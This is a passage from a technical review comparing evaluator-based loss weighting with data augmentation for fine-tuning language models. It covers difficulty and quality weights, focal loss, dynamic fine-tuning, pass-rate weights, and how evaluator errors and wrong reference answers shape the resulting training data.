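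*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps the training solutions fixed and weights each one by how difficult its question is for the model. Wen and colleagues trained language models on 10,000 multiple-choice mathematics questions with solutions written by a much larger model. For each question, the model in training writes two answers, a program checks them, and the weight on the existing solution's loss is 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the share of correct answers. This weight is a noisy estimate of one minus the true success rate, but it is right on average. With one sampled answer, the weight would be 0 or 1, and the method would reduce to selecting hard examples. Wen and colleagues point out that one minus the true success rate is the advantage of a correct solution, R − V with R = 1.

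With the difficulty weight, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 57.4% on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, compared with 52.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 56.4% before any fine-tuning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 26.3%, compared with 17.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 25.8% before any. The weight's main benefit on these two tests was avoiding the drop in scores that ordinary fine-tuning caused.

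### When the evaluator uses the target as its reference

The cancellation fails if the weight depends on the target, and this happens easily when the evaluator compares the generator's answer with that target. Suppose that 80% of the targets for the Australian question are "Canberra" and 20% are "Sydney", and that the evaluator gives a score of 1 if the generator's answer matches the current target and 0 otherwise. If the generator answers "Canberra" with probability a, the average weight is 1 − a for the "Canberra" targets and a for the "Sydney" targets. This is now a weight of the form w(x,t), so the odds of "Canberra" settle where

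a / (1 − a) = 4 × (1 − a) / a

The solution is a = 2/3. The weight raises the probability of the wrong answer from 20% to 33% because it emphasises whichever target the generator produces less often, including errors.

The 2023 formula avoids this because Gabburo and colleagues gave the evaluator the generator's own input sentences as references, so the weight depends on the input and not on the target. Their loss weighting therefore had the same ideal solution as ordinary training on the same data. Any gain from the weights had to come from emphasizing some questions over others, whereas augmentation added new targets and so changed the ideal solution. The program Wen and colleagues used compares only final answers, which should be the same for every correct solution to a question.

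### Focal loss and hard-example mining

The best-known difficulty weight comes from image recognition. An object detector that checks about 100,000 locations in each image finds background at nearly all of them, and these easy cases can dominate the loss. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the model's probability for the correct label. With γ = 2, which worked best in the paper's experiments, a location with p = 0.9 contributes a hundredth of its usual loss and one with p = 0.5 contributes a quarter. Hard-example mining is a stricter version that in effect gives each example a weight of 0 or 1. *A Survey of Deep Learning-based Object Detection* (2019) describes a detector that sorts background locations by their loss and keeps only the highest, at most three for every location with an object.

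Both methods measure difficulty by disagreement with the label, so the target again serves as the reference. The focal loss also lets the gradient pass through its weight. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that a model that minimises this loss still ranks the most probable label first, but that its probabilities are generally wrong for any γ > 0. When such a model gives its top label a probability between 0.5 and 1, the true probability is higher, except in special cases such as an exact tie. If the true split is 80/20, the focal loss with γ = 2 leads to about 63/37. This doesn't affect a detector that reports only the top label, but a generator that samples its answers would give the rarer one almost twice as often as it should.

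The choice of reference also affects how much weight a wrong target gets. Lin and colleagues contrast their focal loss with robust losses, which give less weight to examples with large errors because these may be outliers. Suppose an annotator has typed "Sydney", and the generator already gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 and "Sydney" 0.02. The focal weight for this wrong target is 0.96. If a separate evaluator scores the generator's own answer, "Canberra", at 0.97, the weight 1 − s is only 0.03. A difficulty weight from a separate evaluator can therefore limit the effect of a wrong target, but only on questions the generator already answers well. If the generator also answers "Sydney", the wrong target gets nearly full weight. A quality weight would be low in both cases, provided the evaluator correctly scored "Sydney" as wrong.

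### Weights from the generator's own probabilities

Since 2025, several fine-tuning methods for language models have reversed the focal loss by giving more weight to target tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, introduced Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the generator's current probability for that token, with a stop-gradient on the weight. A target token with probability 0.9 therefore gets 90 times the weight of one with probability 0.01. Wu and colleagues note the contrast with the focal loss and argue that overfitting and memorisation have replaced underfitting as the main problem. In their tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 15.9% on five benchmarks before fine-tuning. After training on 100,000 mathematics problems, it averaged 18.0% with ordinary fine-tuning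 and 31.6% with DFT.

DFT bases this weight on the generator's own probability for each token, without an outside evaluator. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that an improbable token in a target may be valuable new information or an error. The generator's probability alone does not show which, and DFT reduces the weight in both cases.

Whether this helps depends on how well the generator already predicts the training data. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) treats DFT as essentially equivalent to replacing the ordinary loss, −ln p, with −p, and compares the two losses in three domains. On mathematics, where one of the models gave the training tokens an average probability of 0.81 before fine-tuning, −p did clearly better. On medical questions, where the average was about 0.5, there was no real difference. On puzzles with text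 drawn as ASCII art, where it was about 0.01, the ordinary loss did better. Most of the gain in mathematics seems to come from ignoring improbable tokens. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the ordinary loss restricted to tokens with a probability of at least 0.2 reached 38.2%, compared with 36.5% for −p and 22.7% for the ordinary loss on all tokens.

By the derivation for quality weights, if the weight is the generator's current probability of the target, each round's target distribution is proportional to p(t|x) times the generator's latest distribution. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that after k rounds the distribution is proportional to the initial one times p(t|x)^k. In the limit, the most common target in the data takes all the probability. If the data contain 40% "Canberra" and 60% "Sydney", a generator that starts at 80% "Canberra" falls to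 73% after one round, 35% after five and 6% after ten. Weighting by an evaluator's scores would have moved it towards the right answer instead.

Hu and colleagues assume that each round reaches its optimum, which a real training step does not. With two possible answers, however, small steps move the generator in the same direction. The average push on the first answer's logit is π₁π₂(p₁ − p₂), where π₁ and π₂ are the generator's probabilities for the two answers and p₁ and p₂ are their frequencies in the data, so it always favours the more common answer. The push is tiny while either answer is very improbable under the generator, and training often ends long before it reaches the limit.

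This may be why *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) found a somewhat different pattern when it tracked the probabilities of target tokens in held-out medical examples during DFT. The probabilities of tokens the model initially favoured rose close to one, while those of the least favoured fell towards zero. The paper describes this as a self-reinforcing loop, in which tokens with high probabilities get large weights, which raise their probabilities further.

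This loop can make the generator worse. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) analyse DFT as reward-weighted regression. They prove that DFT optimises a tighter lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective than ordinary fine-tuning does, but find that nothing keeps the generator near its starting point. With 10,000 medical training examples, DFT lowered average accuracy from 31.4% to 29.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 33.4%. DFT with an added penalty on the KL divergence from the original model reached 42.0%. With 100,000 examples, DFT reached 38.1% and ordinary fine-tuning reached 35.7%.

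Another remedy is to take the weights from a frozen copy of the original model. The ideal solution is p(t|x) times the frozen model's probability for t, divided by the sum of that product over all targets. This is the quality-weight formula with the frozen model in place of the evaluator. In the example, the generator would settle at 73% "Canberra". Wang and colleagues found that this change alone added 14.8 percentage points to the share of mathematics problems that a seven-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 16 attempts. Probable tokens are not always the ones worth learning, however. In their medical experiment, weighting by the frozen probabilities gave 35.8%, but training only on the less probable half of the tokens gave 35.7%, and training only on the more probable half gave 30.6%, below ordinary fine-tuning.

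Hu and colleagues reintroduce some outside information by showing the frozen copy the correct final answer before it assigns probabilities to the tokens of a solution. By Bayes' rule, each token's weight is the copy's usual probability multiplied by a ratio that exceeds 1 if the token makes the correct answer more likely. The weight thus depends partly on whether a step leads to the right result, much as a step-level evaluator's score would, but without training a separate model.

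## When a weighted loss and added data amount to the same thing

Giving an example a weight of 2 adds as much to the training loss as including it twice, because 2ℓ = ℓ + ℓ, where ℓ is the example's loss. Fractional weights work the same way on average. If training draws examples with probabilities proportional to their weights and applies the ordinary loss to each, the expected gradient has the same direction as the gradient of the weighted loss.

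Augmentation, like filtering, is a 0/1-weighted loss, but on generated answers instead of existing ones. Let a(y) be 1 if the evaluator accepts a generated answer y and 0 if it rejects it. Training on the accepted answers minimises the sum of a(y) ℓ(q, y) over everything the generator wrote. Rejected answers get a weight of zero, not a negative one, so training never directly lowers their probability. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* points out that this also gives the objective an upper bound, which keeps training stable.

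Researchers call the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning when the accepted answers make up the whole training set. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a typical version to train tool-using agents. A frozen copy of the model writes eight solutions to each problem, a checker accepts or rejects each one, and the model trains on the accepted solutions with the ordinary loss. The updated model replaces the frozen copy before the next batch of problems.

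Both methods multiply a starting distribution by a weight, but loss weighting starts from the targets in the dataset, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning starts from the generator's own answers. Suppose 40% of the targets are "Canberra" and 60% are "Sydney", while the generator writes "Canberra" 30% of the time, "It is Canberra" 10% and "Sydney" 60%. A perfect evaluator removes "Sydney" in both cases. The filtered dataset contains only "Canberra", whereas a quarter of the accepted samples are "It is Canberra". The results would be identical only if the dataset had the same mix of answers as the generator's output.

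### One reward function for both methods

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Data Manipulation for Augmentation and Weighting*, derived both loss weighting and data augmentation from a reward R(x, y). Training uses each pair of input x and output y in proportion to exp(R). In ordinary training, R is 1 for every pair in the dataset and −∞ for everything else. Since exp(−∞) is zero, training uses only the existing pairs, all equally. Giving each existing pair its own value φᵢ for R produces loss weighting, with weights proportional to exp(φᵢ). Setting R to 1 for new variants of the existing pairs produces augmentation.

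Hu and colleagues tested weighting and augmentation on classifiers, without a learned evaluator. For augmentation, a language model produced variants of the training sentences by replacing words. A small validation set guided both the weights and the replacements. With 40 training examples per class, accuracy on a five-way sentiment task was 37.0% with augmentation, 36.5% with weighting and 35.9% with the better of two baselines. On film reviews, the figures were 65.6%, 64.8% and 63.7%. Hu and colleagues conclude that augmentation suits small datasets better, but over 15 runs the gap between the two methods on each task is smaller than its standard error.

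The difference was much larger when one class had 20 examples and the other had 1,000. Weighting raised accuracy from 54.9% to 75.1%, while augmentation left it at about 50%, no better than guessing. The language model had learned from the same imbalanced data, so its replacements often changed the class of the sentence. No evaluator screened the variants, so this tested unchecked augmentation, but it shows that two methods with the same formula can give very different results depending on where the added examples come from.

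### Pass-rate weights

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning gives the most training to questions the generator already answers well. If a sampled answer to a question is correct with probability p, then N samples give Np accepted answers on average. With eight samples, that is 7.2 accepted answers when p is 90% and 0.08 when p is 1%. A difficulty weight shifts training toward harder questions instead. Static augmentation in the 2023 study probably shared the bias toward easy questions, although it also kept the original targets.

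Dividing by the pass rate removes most of the bias. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sample N answers to each question and give every correct one a weight of 1/p̂, where p̂ is the share of the N answers that are correct. If N is 8 and one question has two correct answers while another has six, each correct answer gets a weight of 4 for the first question and 4/3 for the second. The weights sum to 8 for both questions, so dividing by N makes the update a plain average over the correct answers, and both questions count equally.

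The weight comes from Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, who maximise the logarithm of the pass rate instead of the pass rate itself. Its gradient is

∇ ln p = ∇p / p = E[∇ ln π(y|x) | y is correct]

The second step holds because ∇p is the average of ∇ ln π(y|x) over all samples, with incorrect samples counted as zero. On a logarithmic scale, an improvement from 1% to 2% is as large as one from 50% to 100%. The expression on the right is also the gradient of ordinary maximum-likelihood training on correct answers. Song and colleagues could therefore use the same loss for web text, written demonstrations and the model's own accepted answers.

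The correction is incomplete with a finite number of samples because a question contributes only if at least one of its N answers is correct. Its average weight is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the probability that a sampled answer is correct.

| Pass rate | No correction | Pass-rate weights, 8 samples | Pass-rate weights, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
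| 1% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tajwar and colleagues found that pass-rate weights outperformed standard reinforcement-learning methods on every model and task they tried. When Song and colleagues trained on mathematics with a little other text mixed in, a model trained with pass-rate weights solved more problems in at least one of several attempts, but a model trained without them was more accurate on a single attempt and kept more of its general knowledge.

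Another approach is to choose which questions to train on. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) keeps questions with both correct and incorrect samples, a limited share of those with only correct samples, and none with only incorrect ones.

### What sampling cannot reach

Augmentation, unlike loss weighting, can supply an answer that the dataset lacks, but only if the generator sometimes writes it. If the generator never solves a question, drawing more samples leaves the bottom row of the table at zero. Loss weighting can still use that question, because the dataset already contains a target for it.

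When successes are rare, the generator also has to write many answers for each accepted one, 100 on average at a pass rate of 1%. Kim and colleagues trained on 18,946 search questions with eight attempts each, so one pass through the data took about 152,000 attempts and as many checks. A quality weight would need 18,946 scores, computed once, and no generation. A difficulty weight falls between the two because it needs at least one new answer and one score per question each time training refreshes the weights.

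Loss weighting is inefficient in a different way, since training has to process an example before it can scale down the example's loss. *DataFlex* (2026), a software framework for choosing and weighting training data, keeps filtering and weighting separate partly because a filter can skip a rejected example altogether. *AutoMixAlign* (2025) notes the same inefficiency when weights are very small and offers a version that samples in proportion to the weights instead.

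### How long a score stays valid

The score of an existing target stays valid as long as the evaluator does not change, but the score of a generated answer describes only the generator that wrote it. If a question's pass rate rises from 10% to 80% during training, a difficulty weight computed at the start becomes far too high. Accepted answers do not become wrong, but they become less like what the current generator would write. Song and colleagues accept a slight delay so that generation and training can run at the same time. A recent copy of the model writes the answers, so the update, as they point out, fits the copy's correct answers rather than the current model's.

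In token-weighting experiments by Wang and colleagues, a frozen copy of the original model gave better weights than the constantly updated model in training. Fine-tuning the copy on as few as 2,000 examples before freezing it substantially reduced performance, and with more fine-tuning, performance fell below that of the constantly updated weights. Freezing alone was not enough, because the benefit came from the original model's probabilities.

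### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make a dataset behave like a smaller one. If the gradients of the examples are independent and equally variable, their weighted average has the same variance as a plain average over

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

examples. This number is the effective sample size. For weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, it is 1.5² / 1.07, or about 2.1. Filtering out the example with the lowest score would leave 2, so the linear weights retain slightly more information. An exponential weight with β = 0.1 would turn the same three scores into an effective sample size of 1.04.

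Augmentation has a similar drawback if it adds many answers to a few questions. Suppose three questions have nine, two and one targets, and the targets for each question have much the same effect on training. Counting each question as one example with a weight of 9, 2 or 1 gives an effective sample size of 12² / (9² + 2² + 1²), or about 1.7 questions. The twelve targets may then provide less variety than one target for each question.

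### Multiplying the loss or sampling more often

Training usually computes each gradient on a small random batch, where weighting an example has a different effect from adding copies of it. Multiplying the example's loss by 6 produces an occasional very large step, while sampling it six times as often produces steps of the usual size more frequently.

An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, analysed a toy problem with two possible solutions. The examples that favour the better solution make up 10% of the data but should count for 60%, so weighting multiplies their loss by 6. At a learning rate of 0.5, the paper's formulas imply that each step multiplies the average squared distance from the better solution by 1.3 under weighting and by 0.55 under resampling. Weighted training can therefore move away from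 the better solution even if it starts close to it.

They also tested real data, averaging over ten runs. To predict which bank customers would open a deposit, they trained a small network on data with about eight refusals for every acceptance. The AUROC was 0.952 with resampling, 0.931 with weighting and 0.928 with neither. On house prices, resampling lowered the mean squared error by 23% compared with no correction, and weighting lowered it by 10% to 13%.

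The gap between weighting and resampling would probably be smaller with evaluator scores than in the toy problem. If all gradients have the same size, the mean squared step under weighting is n/n_eff times that under resampling. This ratio is 3.8 in the toy problem but only 1.4 for weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. It is much higher for exponential weights with a small β, which makes them better candidates for resampling.

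The advantage of resampling may also be temporary. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, trained translation models on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones. When they emphasized Romanian by sampling it more often, the variance in gradient size across batches was 0.62, compared with 2.25 when they weighted its loss, and training converged faster. With enough training, both methods reached the same validation loss. In some runs, heavy resampling repeated the Romanian sentences so often that the model overfit them.

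Weighting can work better than adding data when the amount of training is fixed. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight of the mathematics loss relative to the general-knowledge loss raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.7 to 38.6, and the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, rose slightly from 31.4 to 32.3. The larger weight did not displace other text, as more mathematics data would have. Li, Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in a simple regression problem with two kinds of data, the best separate learning rates with a fixed mix achieve a pair of losses that no change of mix can match under one shared rate. The language-model results come from single runs, and the weights apply to whole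 subject areas, not to scored examples.

### Weights that fade during long training

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights can lose their effect. They trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with relative class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly influenced how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, they saw no clear relationship between the weights and that number across nine random starts. The same happened when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, but with the most extreme weights the predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle, compared with the three or four epochs for which developers typically fine-tune BERT.

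*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains the effect mathematically. Once a linear classifier separates the training examples, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy by scaling up its parameters, while its boundary moves towards the position with the widest margin to the nearest examples on either side. This position depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Copying an example does not move it either, so weights and copies are still equivalent here because neither has a lasting effect. Removing examples or adding different ones can move the boundary. Byrd and Lipton found that discarding part of one class changed the network's predictions, and that weights did not undo the change.

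*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) traced the fading of the weights' effect to the cross-entropy loss, which falls off exponentially for examples the model already classifies confidently. With a loss that falls off more slowly, the weights kept their effect, and test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with weighted cross-entropy. Byrd and Lipton had earlier found that penalizing large parameters restored part of the effect.

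*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studies the early phase of training, when weights do help. The experiment trained a network on images of four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under the ordinary loss, the network could distinguish the common digits by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had progressed evenly on all four by step 70. In the paper's simplified model of the network, weighted and unweighted training end at the same solution, and the weights change only the order of learning.

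These experiments all used classifiers with one label per example. A large generator with one target per question is similar, but quality weights keep their effect when a question has competing targets. Losing that effect over training is therefore a greater concern for difficulty weights. Training in the 2023 study was shorter than in these experiments, so its weights probably still had some effect.

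### Adding generated examples and weighting them

The two uses can also work together. In *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, Grover, Song and colleagues (2019) added generated images to the training data of a classifier for handwritten characters. They weighted each generated image in proportion to c/(1 − c), where c was a second classifier's estimate of the probability that the image was real. Adding the images without weights was not very effective, but weighting them raised accuracy from 66.0% to 68.2%.

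The ratio c/(1 − c) rises steeply near 1, from 9 at c = 0.9 to 99 at c = 0.99. Generated images often have small flaws that reveal they are generated, so many of the weights are close to zero and the effective sample size falls. Grover and colleagues suggest raising the weights to a power below 1 or setting a minimum weight. They also describe drawing images in proportion to their weights, which turns the weights back into a choice of which examples to add.

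A hybrid can work without a fixed threshold if the evaluator scores answers from 0 to 1. According to Song and colleagues, *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) extends pass-rate weights to such scores by averaging over the answers accepted at every possible threshold. Suppose the generator writes two answers equally often and the evaluator scores them 0.9 and 0.3. Both pass at thresholds below 0.3, and only the first passes between 0.3 and 0.9. Averaging gives the first answer five times the weight of the second, compared with three times if the weights equalled the scores.

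Song and colleagues also combined existing text with weighted generated answers in a single training run, using one shared loss. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on reasoning puzzles, mixing worked solutions into both the initial training and the later reinforcement learning. Averaged over two runs, the best mixtures gave higher final accuracy than the usual sequence of separate stages, including on puzzles larger than any in training. Keeping the numbers of examples fixed, they then compared the shared loss with the sum of two separate losses, one for the worked solutions and one for the generated answers, combined using a fixed coefficient. The shared loss gave the highest accuracy in two of the three tests, while separate losses often did better in the third. The best coefficient varied between configurations, so the separate losses needed more tuning.

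## What happens when the evaluator accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones

Accepting a wrong answer does the most damage in augmentation, because the wrong answer becomes a training target. With a difficulty weight, the same mistake only trains the generator too little on that question, because the target is still the reference answer.

### One error in each method

In the earlier question about Australia's capital, the existing target is "Canberra". If the generator writes "Sydney" during augmentation and the evaluator scores it 0.95, the answer passes a threshold of 0.9 and joins the training set at full weight. A generator that fits both targets exactly will then answer "Sydney" half the time. A false rejection does less harm. If the evaluator scores "It is Canberra" at 0.10, the training set lacks a second good wording but keeps the original one. False rejections do more harm when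 accepted answers make up the whole training set, because a question drops out if the evaluator rejects every answer to it.

With a difficulty weight of 1 − s, the evaluator's errors change how much the generator trains on the target "Canberra", but not the target itself. The score of 0.95 for the wrong answer "Sydney" gives the target a weight of 0.05, so the generator barely trains on a question it got wrong. The score of 0.10 for the correct answer "It is Canberra" gives a weight of 0.90, so the generator trains heavily on a question it can already answer.

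A quality weight is computed from the score of a target already in the dataset, so a false acceptance leaves an existing error in place but doesn't add a new one. If the dataset gives "Sydney" as the capital of Australia and the evaluator scores it 0.95, that target keeps nearly the weight it would have had in ordinary training. A false rejection can do more harm, because wrong targets gain the influence that a right one loses. If 40% of the targets are "Canberra" and 60% are "Sydney", scores of 0.10 and 0.30 respectively would cut the learned probability of "Canberra" from 40% to 18%.

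| Method | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | A wrong answer becomes a new target | A right answer stays out of the training set |
| Quality weight | A wrong target already in the data keeps its weight | A right target loses weight, and competing wrong targets gain |
| Difficulty weight | The generator trains too little on a question it gets wrong | The generator trains too much on a question it gets right |

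### When the reference answer is wrong

Difficulty weights are unreliable when the reference answers are wrong. Suppose an annotator entered "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. An evaluator that compares every answer with that reference will reject "Canberra" and accept "Sydney". The difficulty weight is then highest when the generator is right, and it trains the generator towards the wrong answer. A quality weight is close to 1, because the evaluator is comparing the target with itself. Augmentation leaves out the right answer and adds more copies of the wrong one.

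If the training data gives "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, an evaluator that relies on other evidence, such as retrieved passages, can catch the mistake. Augmentation then adds "Canberra" if the generator writes it, but "Sydney" remains as the original target. A quality weight, based on the target's score, nearly removes "Sydney" from training. A difficulty weight, which is larger when the generator's own answer scores low, helps only if the generator already answers "Canberra". If it answers "Sydney", an accurate low score puts a large weight on the wrong target. Falsely accepting the answer would do less harm because the weight would be small.

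Wrong reference answers can be very common. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 600 randomly chosen training examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and corrected 372 (62%). Across five models, reinforcement learning on the original annotations gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. In mathematics, they replaced reference answers with wrong answers the model had written. Accuracy fell steadily, by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 when all of them were. Earlier work had found that models learned well even when every reference was wrong, but Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers in that work's dataset because they were or might be right.

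In these experiments, a wrong reference affected only the reward. In likelihood training, the reference is also the target, so an error in it has a more direct effect. The evaluator in the 2023 study used the generator's input sentences as its references. An error in the target alone would therefore not have changed the scores, but an error in the input sentences could have distorted both the generator's training and the evaluator's scores.

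### The share of correct answers in an augmented set

The evaluator's error rates do not by themselves determine how many accepted answers are right. Let g be the share of the generator's answers that are right, a the true acceptance rate (the share of right answers that pass) and f the false acceptance rate. The share of accepted answers that are right is

P = ga / (ga + (1 − g)f)

Suppose an evaluator accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 60% of the time, the evaluator accepts 54 right answers and 8 wrong ones out of 100, so 87% of the answers added to the training data are right. If the generator is right 10% of the time, the same evaluator accepts 9 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so only 33% of the added answers are right.

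The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

P / (1 − P) = g / (1 − g) × a / f

If the evaluator accepts a fraction a of right answers and a fraction f of wrong ones, filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a/f, which is 4.5 here. Right answers outnumber wrong ones in the accepted set only if g, the fraction of generated answers that are right, exceeds f/(a + f), or about 18%.

Accepted answers can therefore be mostly right overall but mostly wrong on hard questions. If the generator is right 60% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the other half, 71% of all accepted answers are right, but only 33% of those for the hard questions are. Keeping the original targets helps. With eight samples for each hard question, the evaluator accepts on average 0.72 right answers and 1.44 wrong ones, so adding one correct human target raises the share of right targets from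 33% to 54%.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, used a version of this formula with a = 1 and tested its prediction on mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed before the checker had accepted at least one solution and rejected at least one. Human experts re-examined a sample of the accepted solutions and judged 28% wrong for problems that needed two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. Two language models used as judges marked far fewer wrong in the last group, 24.4% and 12.6%. Rao and colleagues attribute many false acceptances to lucky guesses, in which faulty reasoning reaches the right final answer.

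The formula also applies to quality weighting if g is the share of existing targets that are right, and a and f are the average weights of right and wrong targets. A human-written dataset may start at g = 0.95. With a = 0.9 and f = 0.2 as before, right targets would receive 98.8% of the total weight. On hard questions, quality weighting can therefore work with a weaker evaluator than augmentation needs, because most of its targets are already right.

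Augmentation in the 2023 study also started from fairly good answers. Crowd workers judged 77.5% of the baseline's answers on MS-MARCO correct. If its accuracy on the training questions was similar, even an evaluator that accepted correct answers at only twice the rate of wrong ones (a/f = 2) would have produced an added set that was 87% correct. This may partly explain why augmentation worked so well with an imperfect evaluator.

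### What a stricter threshold buys and costs

Raising the threshold lowers both a and f, and it makes the accepted set purer only if f falls by the larger proportion. Suppose a stricter threshold reduces a from 0.9 to 0.6 and f from 0.2 to 0.05:

| Generator accuracy | Threshold | Accepted, per 100 answers | Right answers accepted | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Looser | 62 | 54 | 87% |
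| 60% | Stricter | 38 | 36 | 95% |
| 10% | Looser | 27 | 9 | 33% |
| 10% | Stricter | 10.5 | 6 | 57% |

The stricter threshold discards the lowest-scoring third of the right answers in both cases. These may include the unusual wordings that augmentation could usefully add. The stricter threshold raises purity much more for the weak generator.

Raising the threshold too far can lower purity again. Suppose 2% of wrong answers get near-perfect scores, and an extreme threshold accepts those but only 10% of right answers. Then a/f is 5, compared with 12 at the stricter threshold in the table. If 60% of the generator's answers are right, the share of accepted answers that are right drops from 95% to 88%. In the 2023 study, accuracy was still rising at 0.9, the highest threshold tested.

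Even an evaluator that never errs can be too strict. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied one round of training in linear regression. They fit a model with d parameters to n real examples, use it to predict m new outputs, and add random noise of size σ to the predictions. An evaluator that knows the true values accepts every output within a distance δ of the truth, and the model then trains on the accepted outputs. The number accepted is roughly proportional to

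m × min(1, δ / √(σ² + d/n))

so it falls as δ shrinks.

When training updates every parameter and σ is larger than the original model's error, a stricter threshold helps. The errors in the accepted outputs shrink faster than the number of accepted outputs, and the contribution of the original model's error falls roughly as (δ/σ)⁴. When training updates only some parameters, the risk, or average prediction error, can fall and then rise as the threshold tightens. The frozen parameters keep their errors, which act like noise that no threshold can remove and only many accepted examples can average out. Sheen and Zhou also found that a moderate amount of added noise can work better than very little. If the original model's error dominates the noise, the evaluator mostly accepts outputs for inputs the model already predicts well, so there is less to learn from them.

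### Random and recurring errors

Two evaluators with the same error rates can have very different effects. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on the question or on some property of the answer, such as a keyword. Systematic errors recur on the same kind of output.

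Suppose a generator answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and the evaluator again accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Then 66% of the accepted answers are right in both of the following cases.

- The generator spreads its errors evenly over ten wrong answers, 7% each, and the evaluator accepts a random fifth of them. Each wrong answer then makes up 3.4% of the accepted set, about half its original share.
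- The evaluator accepts one particular wrong answer every time and rejects all the others. If the generator writes that answer 14% of the time, it makes up 34% of the accepted set, more than twice its original share.

When an evaluator selects training data, random errors make the selection less effective, while recurring errors can teach the generator a specific mistake. The same is true when the evaluator's scores weight the training loss. If many examples have the same wrong target, random errors in their scores tend to average out, but an evaluator that always overrates that target will give every copy a high weight.

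Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how many errors a model can tolerate when it trains only on selected data from a generator. In the simplest version, the generator labels each input as one of two classes, and a linear classifier trains on the accepted labels with the cross-entropy loss. The acceptance decisions are independent of one another, and the acceptance rates are the same for both classes. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfect if the generator's error rate is below

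1 / (1 + f/a)

and gets everything wrong if it is above. This condition is equivalent to P > 1/2. For rates of 0.9 and 0.2, the generator can be wrong up to 82% of the time.

The abrupt switch depends on unlimited data. In *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data* (2024), El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues extended the analysis to limited data and to mixtures of real and generated examples, and found a smooth transition. The switch also depends on the classifier outputting only the more probable label. A generator that samples its answers would instead reproduce the mix of right and wrong answers in its training data, so if 51% of the accepted answers to a question were right, it would be right about 51% of the time.

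Feng and colleagues also trained a transformer to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. The generator was within 1% of the true solution on 20.2% of matrices. They kept all of these solutions and a random share of the others, then trained new models on up to ten million examples. The new model was worse than the generator without checking, but perfect checking nearly doubled accuracy. With ten million examples, the new model overtook the generator when 1/(1 + f/a) was about 0.65, meaning the evaluator accepted about 54% of the wrong solutions. By the purity formula, only 32% of the accepted solutions were right, whereas the two-class theory requires more than half. The difference may arise because numerical errors are scattered and many of the wrong solutions are nearly right.

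In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues selected news summaries written by Llama-2, a language model. Selection by the stronger Llama-3 worked about as well as random selection, while selection by Llama-2 itself produced a better model. A model that writes better summaries is therefore not always better at choosing among another model's summaries. Feng and colleagues tested only selection and left weighting to future work.

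### Experiments with noisy evaluators in reinforcement learning

Most recent experiments on evaluator errors use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, and an evaluator, often a program, gives each answer a reward. Training raises the probability of answers whose reward is above the average for that problem and lowers the probability of those below it.

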